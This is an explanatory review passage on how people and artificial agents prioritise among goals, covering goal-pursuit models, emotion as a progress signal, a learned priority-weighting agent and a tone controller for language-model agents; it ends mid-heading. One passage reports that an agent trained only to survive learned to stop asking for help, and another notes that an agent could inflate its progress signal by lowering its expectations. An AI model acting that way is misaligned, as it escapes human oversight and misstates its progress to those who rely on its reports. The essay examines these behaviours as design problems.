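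The experiments also don't explain why distance worked so well in the earlier studies. Ballard and colleagues suggest that people switch to working out time pressure only when the deadlines differ. They compare this with judging whether two moving objects will collide. People compare the distances to the crossing point if the objects have the same speed, and the arrival times if they don't. The comparison is plausible, but each of the four versions used one method throughout, so none of them tested the switch.

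### Three influences at once

Ballard, Neal and colleagues (2022), in *A General Architecture for Modeling the Dynamics of Goal-Directed Motivation and Decision-Making*, present the GOAL architecture, a model for jointly estimating how much distance, deadlines and time pressure affect priority. It has three gradients, each describing how motivation changes with one quantity: the distance to the goal, the time to the deadline, or the rate of progress needed to meet the deadline. When Ballard, Neal and colleagues presented an early version at a 2020 conference, one listener described a goal's motivational value as the weighted sum of the three gradients.

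The gradients can slope either way, so the model can express the rival theories described in *Efficient integration of personal factors into the international classification of functioning* (Tsuda, Manalo and colleagues, 2024) as different settings. On distance, one view is that motivation is highest far from the goal, as in the multiple-goal pursuit model, and another is that it is highest close to the goal. On the required rate, views differ on whether people prefer goals that are easy, moderately difficult or hard to reach. The third experiment with crops supported the moderate-difficulty view, at least for short seasons.

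In three experiments with 294 adults, Ballard and colleagues varied the distance to the goal, the deadline and the type of goal. They found that people relied on distance and the required rate of progress, and to a lesser degree on the time left. They also analysed two decades of professional basketball, where these quantities correspond to the gap in the score, the scoring rate needed to close it in time, and the time on the clock. *Modelling the Dynamics of Goal-Directed Motivation and Decision Making* reports that decisions in the basketball data depended on all three, with weights that varied with the type and importance of the goal.

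These results fit poorly with the farm experiments, in which the deadline had the strongest effect and distance a weak one. Part of the difference may come from how the GOAL architecture separates these effects. A nearer deadline raises the required rate, so the rate gradient can account for some of the deadline's effect, leaving less for time itself. The second farm experiment was meant to rule this out, but only at the start of each season. It seems safe to conclude that urgency raises priority as long as the goal looks reachable. It is less certain whether people also discount a deadline simply because it is distant.

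### Goals to reach and states to avoid

The goals discussed so far have been approach goals, which are states a person wants to reach. An avoidance goal is a state a person wants to stay away from, such as debt above a certain limit. For avoidance goals, the multiple-goal pursuit model reverses the signs of both distance and expectancy, so a higher expectancy lowers the goal's utility.

Ballard, Yeo and colleagues (2016), in *An Integrative Formal Model of Motivation and Decision Making*, tested this together with a second addition, for actions with uncertain results. In the extended model, MGPM*, preferences build up gradually as a person's attention moves from one possible outcome to another, an idea taken from decision field theory (Busemeyer and Townsend, 1993). A student thinking about watering the corn may picture it growing 9 cm, then 3 cm, then 6 cm. Each imagined outcome strengthens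 or weakens the preference for an action according to how much it would help each goal. A cautious person has a higher threshold for how strong a preference must be before acting, and so considers more outcomes first.

When outcomes vary widely, a few lucky ones in a row can push the less useful action over the threshold. The model therefore predicts that differences between goals will affect people's choices less as risk increases. In the experiment, every effect on priorities was weaker when risk was higher.

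Participants with one approach goal and one avoidance goal shifted from the approach goal to the avoidance goal over time. Falling expectancy would produce this shift, since it weakens an approach goal and strengthens an avoidance goal. Participants with two approach goals favoured the one with the larger gap if they were less sensitive to time, and the one with the smaller gap if they were more sensitive. Those with two avoidance goals generally attended to the one with the smaller gap, meaning the closer threat.

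Other evidence on deadlines and avoidance is mixed. *Deadlines make you productive, but what do they do to your motivation?* (2023) cites older theories of conflict in which the urge to avoid something grows faster than the urge to approach it as it gets nearer. Under these theories, a student would be more likely to think about beating her classmates when the exam is weeks away, and about not failing when it is close. The shift in the MGPM* experiment fits that prediction. But according to Tsuda and colleagues, deadlines in the GOAL experiments motivated people more for approach goals than for avoidance goals. People with avoidance goals concentrated on the immediate threat, and often moved towards a less immediate one in the process. For avoidance goals, how near the threat is may matter more than when it ends.

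### Calculating the best choice

All these models describe what people do. To judge whether people divide their effort well, one needs to know the best they could have done. Ballard and colleagues calculated this in *Departures From Optimality* with dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the deadline. It rests on two rules:

- value of an action = the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability × value of the resulting state
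- value of a state = value of the best action available in it

In their example, a consultant has ten weeks for two projects, each with three steps: consulting the people involved, analysing data and writing a report. Every week she favours one project, which then advances by a step with probability 0.8. The other advances with probability 0.3, perhaps because a colleague works on it or an idea comes to her. Each completed project counts as 1 and an unfinished one as 0.

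Suppose someone has one week left to work on two projects. Project A needs one more step and project B needs two, so she cannot finish B in time. She would finish 0.8 projects on average by favouring A and 0.3 by favouring B, so she should choose A.

With two weeks left, she has to consider where the first week might leave her. The second column below gives the number of projects she can expect to complete from each position if she makes the best choice in the last week.

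| Progress in the first week | Projects then expected | Probability if she favours A | Probability if she favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both advance | 1.8 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Only A advances | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Only B advances | 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Neither advances | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Multiplying each probability by the number beside it and adding the results gives an average of 1.17 finished projects if she favours A and 1.22 if she favours B. She should therefore begin with B, the project that is further behind. The advantage comes from the two middle rows. If only B advances, each project needs one more step and both could still be finished, whereas if only A advances, A is done but B is out of reach.

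So the best policy is to work on the project that is further behind while there is time for both, then switch to the one closer to its goal when time runs short. Schmidt and DeShon found the same reversal in people making class schedules. It need not be a human quirk, because a calculation that includes no psychology also produces it. But the timing depends on the probabilities. If the neglected project advances with probability 0.2 instead of 0.3, the two choices tie with two weeks left, and B is better only with three weeks left.

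### How people depart from it

Ballard and colleagues expected people to miss this optimum in a direction that depends on how they see the goals. They based this prediction on prospect theory, which holds that people tend to play safe when they stand to gain and take risks when they stand to lose. In the theory's best-known demonstration, most people prefer a health programme that will certainly save 200 of 600 patients to one with a one-third chance of saving them all. When the same programmes are described by the number who will die, most choose the gamble.

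With two goals, the safe choice is to favour the one in the better position, which makes it more likely that at least one succeeds. The risky choice is to favour the one in the worse position and try to achieve both. Ballard and colleagues therefore predicted that people would neglect the goal in the worse position when pursuing approach goals and favour it too much when pursuing avoidance goals.

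Twenty people each completed 144 trials. In half the trials, participants tried to raise a blue score and a green score to 10, and earned 3 pence for each success. In the other half, they started above 10, tried not to fall below it, and lost 3 pence for each failure. Each action had an 80% chance of success for one score and a 20% chance for the other. Participants knew these figures, so ignorance of the odds cannot explain their mistakes. The chance of achieving both goals ranged from about 95% in the easiest trials to about 5% in the hardest.

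Participants favoured the worse-placed goal in about 45% of their decisions with approach goals and about 65% with avoidance goals. These percentages alone don't show a bias because the best choice depends on the situation, so Ballard and colleagues compared 28,165 decisions with the optimal ones in the same positions. With approach goals, participants chose the worse-placed goal less often than they should have (β = −0.46), with odds about 0.4 times those of the optimal program. With avoidance goals, they chose it more often than they should have (β = 0.09), with odds about 1.2 times those of the optimal program. Both differences were statistically significant, but the bias towards caution with approach goals was much larger than the bias towards risk with avoidance goals.

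Whether the caution was a mistake depends on what people wanted. In the calculation, two successes are worth twice as much as one. Ballard and colleagues suggest that the first may bring more pleasure than the second, which can change the best choice. If the consultant's second success is worth only half as much as the first, she should favour A with two weeks left, by 1.07 to 1.06. In the experiment, both successes paid 3 pence, so caution did cost participants money. They may also have misjudged their chance of achieving both goals, or how much time they had. The experiment didn't test these explanations.

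The direction of the bias may differ in other settings. In an earlier gambling study with no specific goal, people who had just won became more willing to take risks with gains. The sizes of the two effects are also rough estimates, because they come from only 20 participants doing one artificial task.

Prystawski and colleagues (2020) found a wider gap between human and optimal goal pursuit in a more complex, changing environment. Human goal pursuit was much less efficient than the optimum and qualitatively different from it. They attribute this to limits on how much people can attend to and how far ahead they can plan.

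### What a machine should copy

When a problem is as small as the consultant's, a program that can work backwards from the deadline doesn't need the human rule. Two projects with three steps each can be in 16 combinations of states, so there are 160 cases to solve over ten weeks. But each additional such project multiplies the number of combinations by four, so ten projects have more than a million and twenty have about a trillion. The calculation also requires the probability of every outcome. The participants in the experiment knew these probabilities, but an agent at work usually has to learn them.

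A cheap rule is therefore worth having for larger problems, and small problems can show how good it is. To test the multiple-goal pursuit model without either repair, take project A with one step left and project B with two, and assume that each step on a favoured project takes 1.25 weeks on average, because it succeeds with probability 0.8. The outcome then depends on γ, the sensitivity to time:

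| γ | Choice with two weeks left | Choice in the last week, if nothing has advanced | Projects expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B | B | 1.15 |
| 1 | B | A | 1.22 |
| 2 | A | A | 1.17 |

With γ at 1, the simple rule matches the optimum. With γ at 0.5, an agent following it can spend the last week on a project it cannot finish, and with γ at 2, the agent gives up on the second project too early. A designer could look for a good value of γ on problems small enough to solve exactly and then use it on larger ones, though that value may not be best for them.

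Some human habits may be good solutions to limits that machines don't share. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Proactivity and Goal Pursuit* bases its theory of goal pursuit on limited attention and planning ability, and Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that people's attachment to their chosen goals partly saves mental resources. Machines have limits too, but these differ from human ones and call for different shortcuts.

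Human discounting is risky to copy. With the formula from temporal motivation theory and Γ at 1 per day, £50 tomorrow has a present value of £25 and £100 in five days has one of about £17, so the agent takes the £50. If both payments are ten days further off, the values are about £4 and £6, and the agent prefers the £100. An agent that planned this way would choose the larger reward in advance, then abandon that plan as the smaller one came near, as people do. The usual discounting in reinforcement learning multiplies value by the same factor for every step of delay, which keeps the order of the two rewards fixed.

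Even without such reversals, steep discounting favours whatever is due next. Ballard and colleagues describe an employee who keeps neglecting an important year-end report to write weekly briefs for clients. Suppose the report is due in 25 weeks and the next brief in one, with equal time pressure and expectancy. If Γ is 1 per week, the report has to be 13 times as important as the brief to get any attention, and when the brief is finished, another takes its place. Ballard and colleagues recommend setting intermediate deadlines for the report or reserving hours for it. The designer of an artificial agent could do the same, or set Γ to 0.

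An agent that copied human biases about gains and losses would choose differently depending on whether its designer had described a task as points to earn or points to keep. The optimal program would make the same choice under either wording, as long as the outcomes were worth the same. A designer who wants caution, for example because finishing one project matters far more than finishing a second, can build it into the values of the outcomes, where other people can see and change it.

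Under the version of the model that best fitted the farm experiments, a permanent goal such as keeping a safe distance from people would never get priority, because time pressure approaches zero and the discount approaches its maximum as the time available grows. Ballard and colleagues expect people to prioritize by distance from the goal when a deadline is vague or absent, and to stop discounting when there is none. An agent that has goals with and without deadlines would need a rule for comparing them, which cannot be derived from the farm experiments because every crop had a deadline.

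## How emotion reports progress and shifts effort

Two students with the same deadline have each written half of a 2,000-word essay. One expected to have written only a quarter by now and is pleased, while the other expected to be nearly done and is worried. If both expect to write equally fast from here on, the multiple-goal pursuit model gives the essay the same priority for each of them. Carver and Scheier thought the difference in feeling also matters. In their 1990 account, feelings come from another feedback loop, which monitors how fast a person is progressing.

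### The rate loop

Carver and Scheier, in *Control Processes and Affect*, place this rate loop alongside the loop that closes the gap. Its input is the speed at which the discrepancy shrinks, and its reference value is the speed the person expects or intends. The comparator subtracts one from the other, and the person experiences the difference as affect, meaning positive or negative feeling:

affect = actual rate of progress − expected rate of progress

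Cruise control similarly compares a car's speed with a set speed, regardless of the distance to the destination. The expected rate can be implicit, so a person may feel behind without having set a timetable.

The loop also changes effort. According to Fulford, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit*, the model predicts that people try harder when progress falls below the expected rate and ease off when it exceeds that rate. Psychologists call the easing off "coasting". One simple way to write the adjustment is

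minutes next hour = minutes this hour − k × (words written − words expected)

Suppose k is 0.05 and a student has 2,000 words to write. She expects to write 400 words an hour, and she writes 10 words a minute while she is working. In the first hour she works for 50 minutes. In the fourth hour she reaches a difficult passage and slows to 8 words a minute.

| Hour | Minutes of work | Words written | Difference from 400 | Words left |
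|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 500 | +100 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 45 | 450 | +50 | 1,050 |
| 3 | 42.5 | 425 | +25 | 625 |
| 4 | 41.25 | 330 | −70 | 295 |

She feels best after the first hour, with three quarters of the essay still to write, and worst after the fourth, when she is closest to finishing. Because she started well, by the third hour she spends 7.5 minutes less on the essay than in the first, and she can use that time to phone her brother. After the bad fourth hour, the rule adds 3.5 minutes back to the essay.

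Without the difficult passage, she would have settled at 40 minutes and 400 words an hour and felt neither good nor bad. In this theory, steady progress at the expected rate brings no pleasure, but lowering the expected rate brings some pleasure even when progress doesn't speed up.

Coasting keeps a person with several goals from spending time on one that is already going well enough, though it looks like a fault if one considers only the essay. *Cybernetic Control Processes and the Self-Regulation of Behavior* presents coasting as one of two predictions that set the model apart from other theories. The other is that approaching something good and avoiding something bad can each produce good or bad feelings. For example, a person escaping a threat feels relief if the escape is going faster than expected and anxiety if it is going too slowly.

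The rate loop and the multiple-goal pursuit model can lead to opposite predictions about slow progress. When a person finds that each page of an essay takes longer than planned, she works harder according to the rate loop, but in the multiple-goal pursuit model her expectancy falls, which can push the essay down her list. Both could happen if effort rises while the goal still looks reachable and falls once it doesn't, but then a single rule linking feeling to effort is not enough.

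### Emotion as an interrupt

In 2003 Carver extended the rate loop from one goal to many, borrowing from Simon's (1967) theory of emotion. Simon's paper, *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, replied to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that computer models of thinking lacked emotions and pursued one motive at a time. Simon assumed that the brain, too, can do only a few things at once, and asked how such a system could meet many needs.

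Much of Simon's answer involves no emotion. A routine such as walking to a certain address uses smaller routines for walking a block and crossing a street, and each needs a way to end. He lists four: the person reaches the goal, gets a result that is good enough, runs out of the time allowed, or has tried everything without success. Meanwhile, other goals can wait in a queue. This works if all the goals together need only a small part of the available time, and if each joins the queue early enough. Hunger, for example, has to begin while the body still has enough food reserves to last until the person finds a meal.

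A queue fails when something cannot wait, such as an approaching car. Simon therefore adds an interrupt system with two requirements. Some process must keep watch almost continuously while the main work goes on, and it must be able to set that work aside. The person may resume the work later or abandon it. He distinguishes three sources of interruption:

- sudden events in the surroundings, such as a loud noise
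- bodily needs, which grow with the hours of deprivation until they cross a threshold
- thoughts and memories, such as one that arouses anxiety

Simon identified this system with emotion because sudden, intense stimuli disrupt brain activity, arouse the body and bring strong feelings. He thought the evidence of his time favoured the view that the interruption causes the bodily arousal rather than the reverse.

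Carver similarly treated negative affect as a signal to give a neglected goal higher priority. He added that positive affect indicates that a goal can safely have lower priority for a while. If another goal needs attention, effort can then move to it. Fulford and colleagues describe the result as "satisficing" (Simon's term for accepting what is good enough instead of seeking the best) across the whole set of goals.

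Simon's interrupt can stop the student's work once a threshold is crossed, whether her essay is going well or badly. The rate loop tracks her progress and can shift a few minutes from one goal to another without stopping anything. Muraven's proposed artificial agent needs the rate loop to adjust effort to progress, but an agent working near people would also need the interrupt.

### Do people coast?

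Fulford and colleagues looked for coasting in everyday life. Their final sample included 12 adults with bipolar disorder who were not in an episode of mania or depression, and 12 adults with no history of either. Each chose three goals for the coming weeks, such as eating two healthy meals a day or spending an hour a day with a son. Three times a day for 21 days, they rated each goal from 0 to 4 on how much effort they had made, how much closer they had come, and how much closer they expected to come by the next report.

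When progress exceeded expectations by one point, effort then fell by 0.34 points on average. When progress fell short by one point, effort rose by 0.25. Participants with bipolar disorder eased off significantly less after unexpectedly good progress, but they responded to poor progress much as the others did. Fulford and colleagues suggest this could be one route into mania, in which an early success leads to more and more effort instead of rest. The study did not follow anyone into a manic episode, so this remains a hypothesis.

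The design doesn't rule out more ordinary explanations. Someone who has an unusually energetic morning will probably make more progress than usual and then return to normal effort in the afternoon, even if no feedback loop exists. Some of the goals were also daily quotas, so a father who has spent his hour with his son by midday may stop because he has met his goal, rather than because he is coasting. The analysis related progress directly to effort, without measuring whether feelings linked them.

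An experiment with random feedback avoids most of these problems. Thürmer, Scheier and Carver, in *On the mechanics of goal striving*, had people judge whether strings of letters were words, and promised a bonus for reaching both a target number of correct answers and a target number of fast ones. Halfway through, they told participants at random that they were above or below target on one of the goals. Those who heard that they were ahead on a goal then did worse on it and better on the other. In the first of two experiments, hearing that they were ahead also improved their mood, and the second showed that mood helped cause the shift.

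This is the best evidence for Carver and Scheier's prediction, but the task made shifting easy to produce. People tend to make fewer mistakes when they stop hurrying, so the drop in speed and the gain in accuracy may be one change rather than two. With unrelated goals, such as writing an essay and phoning a brother, easing off one does not automatically improve the other.

Outside the laboratory, how a good feeling affects effort depends on the kind of feeling. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Eunjin Seo and Erika Patall describe tracking college students' feelings about their academic goals and their study time every day for five or fourteen days. Students who felt good about their progress tended to study less the next day, and pride was responsible. Enjoyment, which comes from the activity itself, and enthusiasm, which is about the future, did not have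 the same effect. This fits the rate loop fairly well, since pride is the only one of the three that is about progress already made.

The students' negative feelings fit the thermostat comparison less well, because the pattern depended on self-control. Only students who reported high self-control studied more after a bad day. Among the others, negative feelings, especially shame, preceded less study.

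### When good feeling strengthens pursuit

Other studies find that feeling good helps people continue. In *Motivational and emotional determinants of health goal progress in inflammatory bowel disease*, patients with stronger positive emotions at one assessment reported more progress on their personal health goals at the next, and that progress predicted stronger positive emotions at the third. The study interprets this as an upward cycle, the opposite of how a thermostat works. Aenugu and O'Doherty found that people persist with goals on which they have built momentum, which is also hard to reconcile with coasting.

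Some of the disagreement may come from what the studies measured. The patients reported their progress, not their effort, and a cheerful person may rate the same progress more highly. The time between assessments also matters, because someone can take Tuesday off after a good Monday and still be more committed a month later.

Not every feeling reflects progress toward a goal. A sunny morning can improve someone's mood whether or not her essay is going well. *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* reviews 25 years of experiments on affect and effort, including many in which the emotional cues were unrelated to performance on the task. Researchers measured effort through the heart and circulation, and found that the effect of the cues depended on how hard the task was and what participants could earn by doing well.

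Louro, Pieters and Zeelenberg (2007), in *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit*, propose that the effect of emotion on effort depends on how close the goal is. They tested this with a diary study and two experiments. Positive and negative feelings about a goal had opposite effects depending on how far away the goal was. According to Fulford and colleagues, all three studies found that when people were fairly close to a goal, positive feelings led them to shift effort from it to another goal. When the goal was still far away, positive feelings encouraged them to keep working on it.

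In Louro and colleagues' account, feelings act through expectancy. A hump-shaped relation between expectancy and effort would produce the reversal. People try hardest when success is possible but not assured, and they save their effort when the goal looks hopeless or safe. Take, purely for illustration,

effort = 4 × expectancy × (1 − expectancy)

and suppose that good progress raises expectancy by 0.2.

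| Distance to the goal | Expectancy before | Expectancy after | Effort before | Effort after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Near | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The same good news raises effort by half when the goal is far away but cuts it by more than half when the goal is near. Read from right to left, the table shows that a setback makes a person give up when the goal is far away and try harder when it is close. This also qualifies the goal gradient, because someone who feels good about a nearly finished goal may turn to something else.

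Ayelet Fishbach and Ravi Dhar offered a different explanation in *Goals as Excuses or Guides* (2005). They argued that people can see the same action as a sign of progress toward a goal or of commitment to it. A person who has been to the gym may think "I've done my bit" and order dessert, or "I'm someone who looks after my health" and order salad.

In one of their experiments, dieters marked how far they were from their ideal weight on a scale that ended at either 5 or 25 pounds. The same few pounds looked smaller on the longer scale, so dieters who used it felt they had made more progress. When later offered a chocolate bar or an apple as a parting gift, 85% of them chose the chocolate, compared with 58% of those who used the shorter scale. In another experiment, students who considered whether studying showed their commitment were less interested in spending the evening on something else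 than students who considered how much progress studying had brought.

The distinction fits into the multiple-goal pursuit model, where valence is importance multiplied by distance. Suppose a goal has an importance of 1 and a session of work cuts its distance from 8 to 6. If the person thinks only of progress, valence falls from 8 to 6. If the session also convinces her that she cares about the goal, raising its importance to 1.5, valence rises to 9. The published model treats importance as constant during an experiment, so it can represent the dieter who takes the chocolate but not the gym-goer who becomes more committed.

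Both explanations are needed, because someone can be far from a goal and feel that she has done enough for today, or close to it and more committed than ever. Together, Louro and colleagues and Fishbach and Dhar give good reason to doubt that a positive feeling always has the same effect on effort.

### What a designer would have to specify

Muraven suggests giving an artificial agent something like emotions, so that progress shifts its priorities. An engineer building this must first decide what the signal measures. It could track the rate of progress, track the distance left to the goal, or warn of urgent events. Any of these could be called an emotion, but each would lead the agent to choose different tasks.

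If the signal measures a rate, it needs an expected rate for comparison and a period over which to average. If an agent measured its progress every second, its signal would swing between strongly positive and strongly negative, and if it measured every month, it would learn too late that it had fallen behind. It also matters how the expected rate is set, because an agent that can revise it freely can improve its signal just by expecting less. This is a milder form of the self-deception that Muraven wanted to rule out.

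The direction of the effect matters most. In the essay example, a positive k makes the student coast. With k at −0.05, her good first hour would lead her to work 55 minutes in the second, and her even better result then would lead her to try to work 62.5 minutes in the third, more than the hour contains. An agent with a negative k would put all its effort into whichever goal happened to go well first, which is close to what Fulford and colleagues fear happens in mania. The experiments suggest that people either coast or work harder depending on how near the goal is and how they interpret their success. A designer who wanted the same flexibility in an agent would have to specify when k changes sign and which goal receives the effort freed by coasting.

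### Learning which objective should come first

If the agent learns these rules, engineers don't have to write them by hand. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a small example in which an agent learns from one high-level goal, staying alive, when to favour each of its lower objectives. They call the result an "emotional preference", by which they mean a way of setting priorities, not a model of human feeling.

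Their psychological starting point is Agnes Moors's goal-directed theory, in which a person compares a present, expected or imagined situation with a desired one and selects the behaviour that should reduce the difference. Several of these cycles run at once and compete for control. The cycles that people call emotional tend to involve especially valuable goals but otherwise work like the rest. Emotion therefore needs no separate module, and Moors's cycles are closer to the ordinary goal loop than to Carver and Scheier's rate loop.

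The agent has two parts, which Liu and colleagues trained one after the other. The inner part is a controller for multi-objective reinforcement learning. For each possible action, it estimates the future reward on every objective separately, and it chooses the action with the highest weighted sum. Suppose it estimates that picking fruit will bring 5 points of achievement and use 1 point of energy, while heading for a battery will bring no achievement and 8 points of energy. With weights of 0.9 on achievement and 0.1 on energy, fruit scores 4.4 and the battery 0.8. With the weights reversed, fruit scores −0.4 and the battery 7.2. Liu and colleagues trained the controller with many different weights, so that it can act on any it receives, and then froze it.

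The outer part is a second network that sets the weights. At every step it goes through the same sequence:

1. The network receives the current state, such as the agent's position, its energy and the batteries that remain.
2. It produces one weight per objective, all positive and adding up to 1.
3. The frozen controller acts on those weights.
4. The network receives a reward of 1 if the agent is still alive and 0 if the game has ended.

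The network must learn which weights keep the agent alive longest, because no built-in rule makes it favour energy when energy is low. Other methods adjust the weights with a fixed feedback rule.

The test was a game on a three-by-three grid with one fruit tree and one box of one to three batteries. The agent starts with 6 energy points, and every action uses 1. A piece of fruit earns 5 achievement points, and a battery refills the energy. The game ends when the agent asks for help or runs out of energy. If it runs out, it also loses 10 achievement points. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over 200,000 games. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

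| How the weights were set | Steps survived | Fruit collected | Requests for help per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by the outer network | 14.97 ± 4.18 | 1.37 | 0.64 |
| Best fixed weights (0.5 and 0.5) | 12.88 ± 4.34 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten rule based on batteries left | 14.53 ± 4.11 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten rule based on energy | 11.81 ± 5.21 | 1.47 | 0.90 |
| No weights: trained directly to survive | 16.00 ± 4.08 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

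The learned weights beat every fixed setting by at least two steps. However, the energy-based rule, which favoured batteries whenever the agent had 3 points or fewer, did worse than the best fixed weights, so changing the weights is not enough by itself. The rule probably took effect too late, because an agent with 3 points can make only two moves and then collect a battery, while the box may be four moves away.

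The other handwritten rule put all the weight on energy while any battery remained and all of it on achievement afterwards. It came within half a step of the learned weights, which followed a similar pattern. In 93.3% of the 2,760 situations where the network put nearly all the weight on achievement, there were no batteries left to collect. The network also used intermediate weights. In one game it moved from all the weight on energy to 0.27 on achievement just before collecting a battery, then to all on achievement while it went for fruit, and back towards energy as its supply ran down.

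The agent is rewarded only for surviving, yet it pursues fruit, probably because of how the frozen controller behaves. When energy has too much weight, the controller tends to ask for help once the batteries are gone, which ends the game. When achievement has the weight, the controller keeps picking fruit and so survives a few more steps. The switch to achievement resembles a person turning to her ambitions once her needs are met, but the network may simply have found the setting that keeps the controller from ending the game.

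Most of the spread in survival times comes from the game, which is why it is so large compared with the half-step difference. An agent that always waits until its last point of energy before taking a battery survives 6 steps plus 5 for each battery, so 11, 16 or 21 steps. If the three cases are equally common, the average is 16.00 and the standard deviation 4.08, exactly the figures for the agent trained directly to survive. That agent therefore plays about as well as possible. With 200,000 games, chance in the testing cannot explain the lead of the learned weights over the battery rule. But the spreads describe differences between games, not between training runs, and the results of a second network trained from scratch might differ from the first by more than half a step.

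Direct training performs better because it can produce any behaviour, while the outer network can only choose among behaviours the frozen controller already has. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss and show that there is no loss if those behaviours include the best policy. The same pattern held in a larger version of the game with danger zones and a third objective, safety. The agent survived there for an average of 14.81 steps with the learned weights and 16.26 with direct training, with spreads of more than 9 steps.

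In return, the method mainly lets people see the agent's priorities. An engineer who wants to know why the agent walked past the tree can look up the weights at that step. She could train a new outer network for a different high-level goal without teaching the agent to find batteries again. Liu and colleagues also cite fruit collection as an advantage, since the agent trained directly to survive collected almost none. This argument is weaker because the survival reward gave no credit for fruit. An engineer who wants survival and fruit could reward both, and Liu and colleagues did not compare their agent with one trained directly that way.

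With any fixed weights, the controller asked for help in practically every game. Under the network trained for survival, the rate fell to 0.64, and direct training almost eliminated the requests. Asking for help ends the game, so an agent rewarded only for lasting longer has little reason to ask. The choice of high-level goal can therefore suppress a behaviour that a designer might value, even though nobody lowered the reward for it.

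In Carver and Scheier's terms, the network has no emotions, because it sets the weights from the current state alone and cannot detect whether progress is faster or slower than expected. Two agents with the same energy, position and supplies get the same weights even if one has just had a run of good luck. Liu and colleagues suggest adding memory later. For now, their agent gives priority to the objective that matters most in the present situation, as Moors's theory describes, and coasting remains untested. The game is also small, with about 70,000 possible states in its basic version, and the agent always knows where everything is.

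### Regulating tone instead of goals

A system can have a variable called arousal that does not affect its goals. *Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026) describes a controller for agents built on large language models, designed to keep the agent calm and reasonable when a user insults it, flatters it or argues in circles.

A small language model rates each incoming message for intensity, from 0 to 1, and for valence, from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly). The controller itself is ordinary code that receives only these numbers and a measure of repetition. It calculates

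provocation = intensity × max(0, −valence)

new arousal = old arousal + g × provocation − d

and keeps the result within fixed limits. Sharma has not published the constants g and d. If g were 0.5 and d were 0.1, a message with an intensity of 0.8 and a valence of −0.5 would have a provocation of 0.4 and raise arousal by 0.1. Five such messages would raise it to 0.5, and five friendly ones would bring it back to zero. A heated but friendly message has a provocation of zero, however intense it is.

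When arousal is high, the controller instructs the language model to respond to the evidence without returning the hostility. It also lowers the temperature, which sets how random the model's word choice is. When the conversation becomes repetitive, the controller prompts the model for a new angle. When the user becomes civil after an attack, it tells the model that the tension is over.

Sharma tested the controller on four models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, and each model judged the replies of all four. The judges rated the regulated replies as calmer in 15 of the 16 combinations of judge and model, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. But the ordinary agents used for comparison had no instruction to stay calm, so adding one sentence to their prompt might have achieved much of the same effect. Sharma plans to test this.

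He thinks the clearest evidence is that arousal rose under attack and fell after an apology with all four models. But the controller's readings came from the user's messages, which followed a fixed script, so the rise and fall would have been nearly the same whatever the models had replied. In a real feedback loop, the agent's calm answer might soothe the user and change the next reading, but a fixed script cannot show whether that happens.

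Gubernaut's arousal measures how other people are treating the agent rather than how the agent's own work is going, which is what affect measures in Carver and Scheier's theory. An agent using Gubernaut could keep answering an angry customer politely without registering that it had fallen behind on the refund. The repetition measure comes closest to goal regulation, because repetition is often a sign of being stuck, but it changes how the model approaches its next reply, not which task it prioritizes.

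## How people stay on a goal and why they switch

People have to reconsider their goals sometimes to notice changes that matter, but doing so constantly may keep them from finishing anything. In the multiple-goal pursuit model, for example, a simulated person alternates between two goals until time runs out. Real people also spend time on the reconsidering itself.

Goschke and Dreisbach, in *Conflict-Triggered Goal Shielding*, describe a trade-off between two processes. Goal shielding suppresses competing goals and distractions while a person pursues one goal. Background monitoring checks for anything that might justify a switch, such as the smell of fire while someone is preparing a talk. Stronger shielding makes the person more likely to miss the fire, but they become easier to distract from the talk if they monitor more closely.

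### How people shield a goal

*Forgetting all else* (Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, 2002) reports six studies of goal shielding. Activating a goal that people were committed to made their other goals less accessible, meaning that those goals came to mind less readily. Psychologists usually measure accessibility by how fast people respond to words connected with a goal. The size of the effect depended on people's commitment to the goal, their tenacity, their anxiety or depression, and their need for closure, which is a preference for firm answers over open questions.

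People also suppressed an alternative goal more if it served the same higher purpose as the current goal, and less if it helped them reach the current goal. So a student writing an essay to do well in her course should find it harder to think about revising for the exam, which serves the same purpose, than about fetching a book she needs for the essay. Shielding a goal from alternatives helped people pursue and attain it.

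A related process makes competing activities less attractive. Roman (2018), in *Interpersonal Protection*, describes research by Ayelet Fishbach, Yaacov Trope and others in which students with an active achievement goal rated leisure activities more negatively. In one experiment, people took a dull reading test either alone or with an experimenter present. Those who were alone had to strengthen their own motivation, but the others did not, apparently because being watched motivated them enough.

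In four studies, Roman tested whether thinking of someone who helps you resist distraction strengthens shielding. Most of the effects depended on participants' self-control, and several were only marginally significant. Experiments that use words to activate goals also warrant caution. Harris, Coburn and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which reading words like "strive" had improved people's performance on a demanding task. In their first attempt, with 98 participants, the words had no effect. This weakens the case for relying on similar methods without replication, though it doesn't refute Shah and colleagues, who studied people's own goals.

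Goschke and Dreisbach directly measured the downside of shielding. Forty students saw arrows that pointed up, down, left or right and appeared in one of four places on a screen. Half the students reported each arrow's direction, and the other half reported its location. All of them also had to press the space bar whenever a rare cue appeared, which in some blocks was any arrow pointing down and in others any arrow at the bottom of the screen. Each student saw 36 cues in 1,224 trials. For half of the cues, direction and location conflicted, as when an arrow at the top pointed down.

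Students missed more cues when there was a conflict, especially when the cue depended on the feature they were otherwise supposed to ignore. Goschke and Dreisbach conclude that conflict immediately strengthens shielding, and that the extra concentration makes people overlook other things. General difficulty alone would not obviously affect these cues more than the others, although it might if the others were so easy that students noticed nearly all of them even during a conflict. The experiment also covers only about a second of shielding, while a person who writes for three hours has to keep suppressing other goals for much longer.

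### Muraven's goal fatigue

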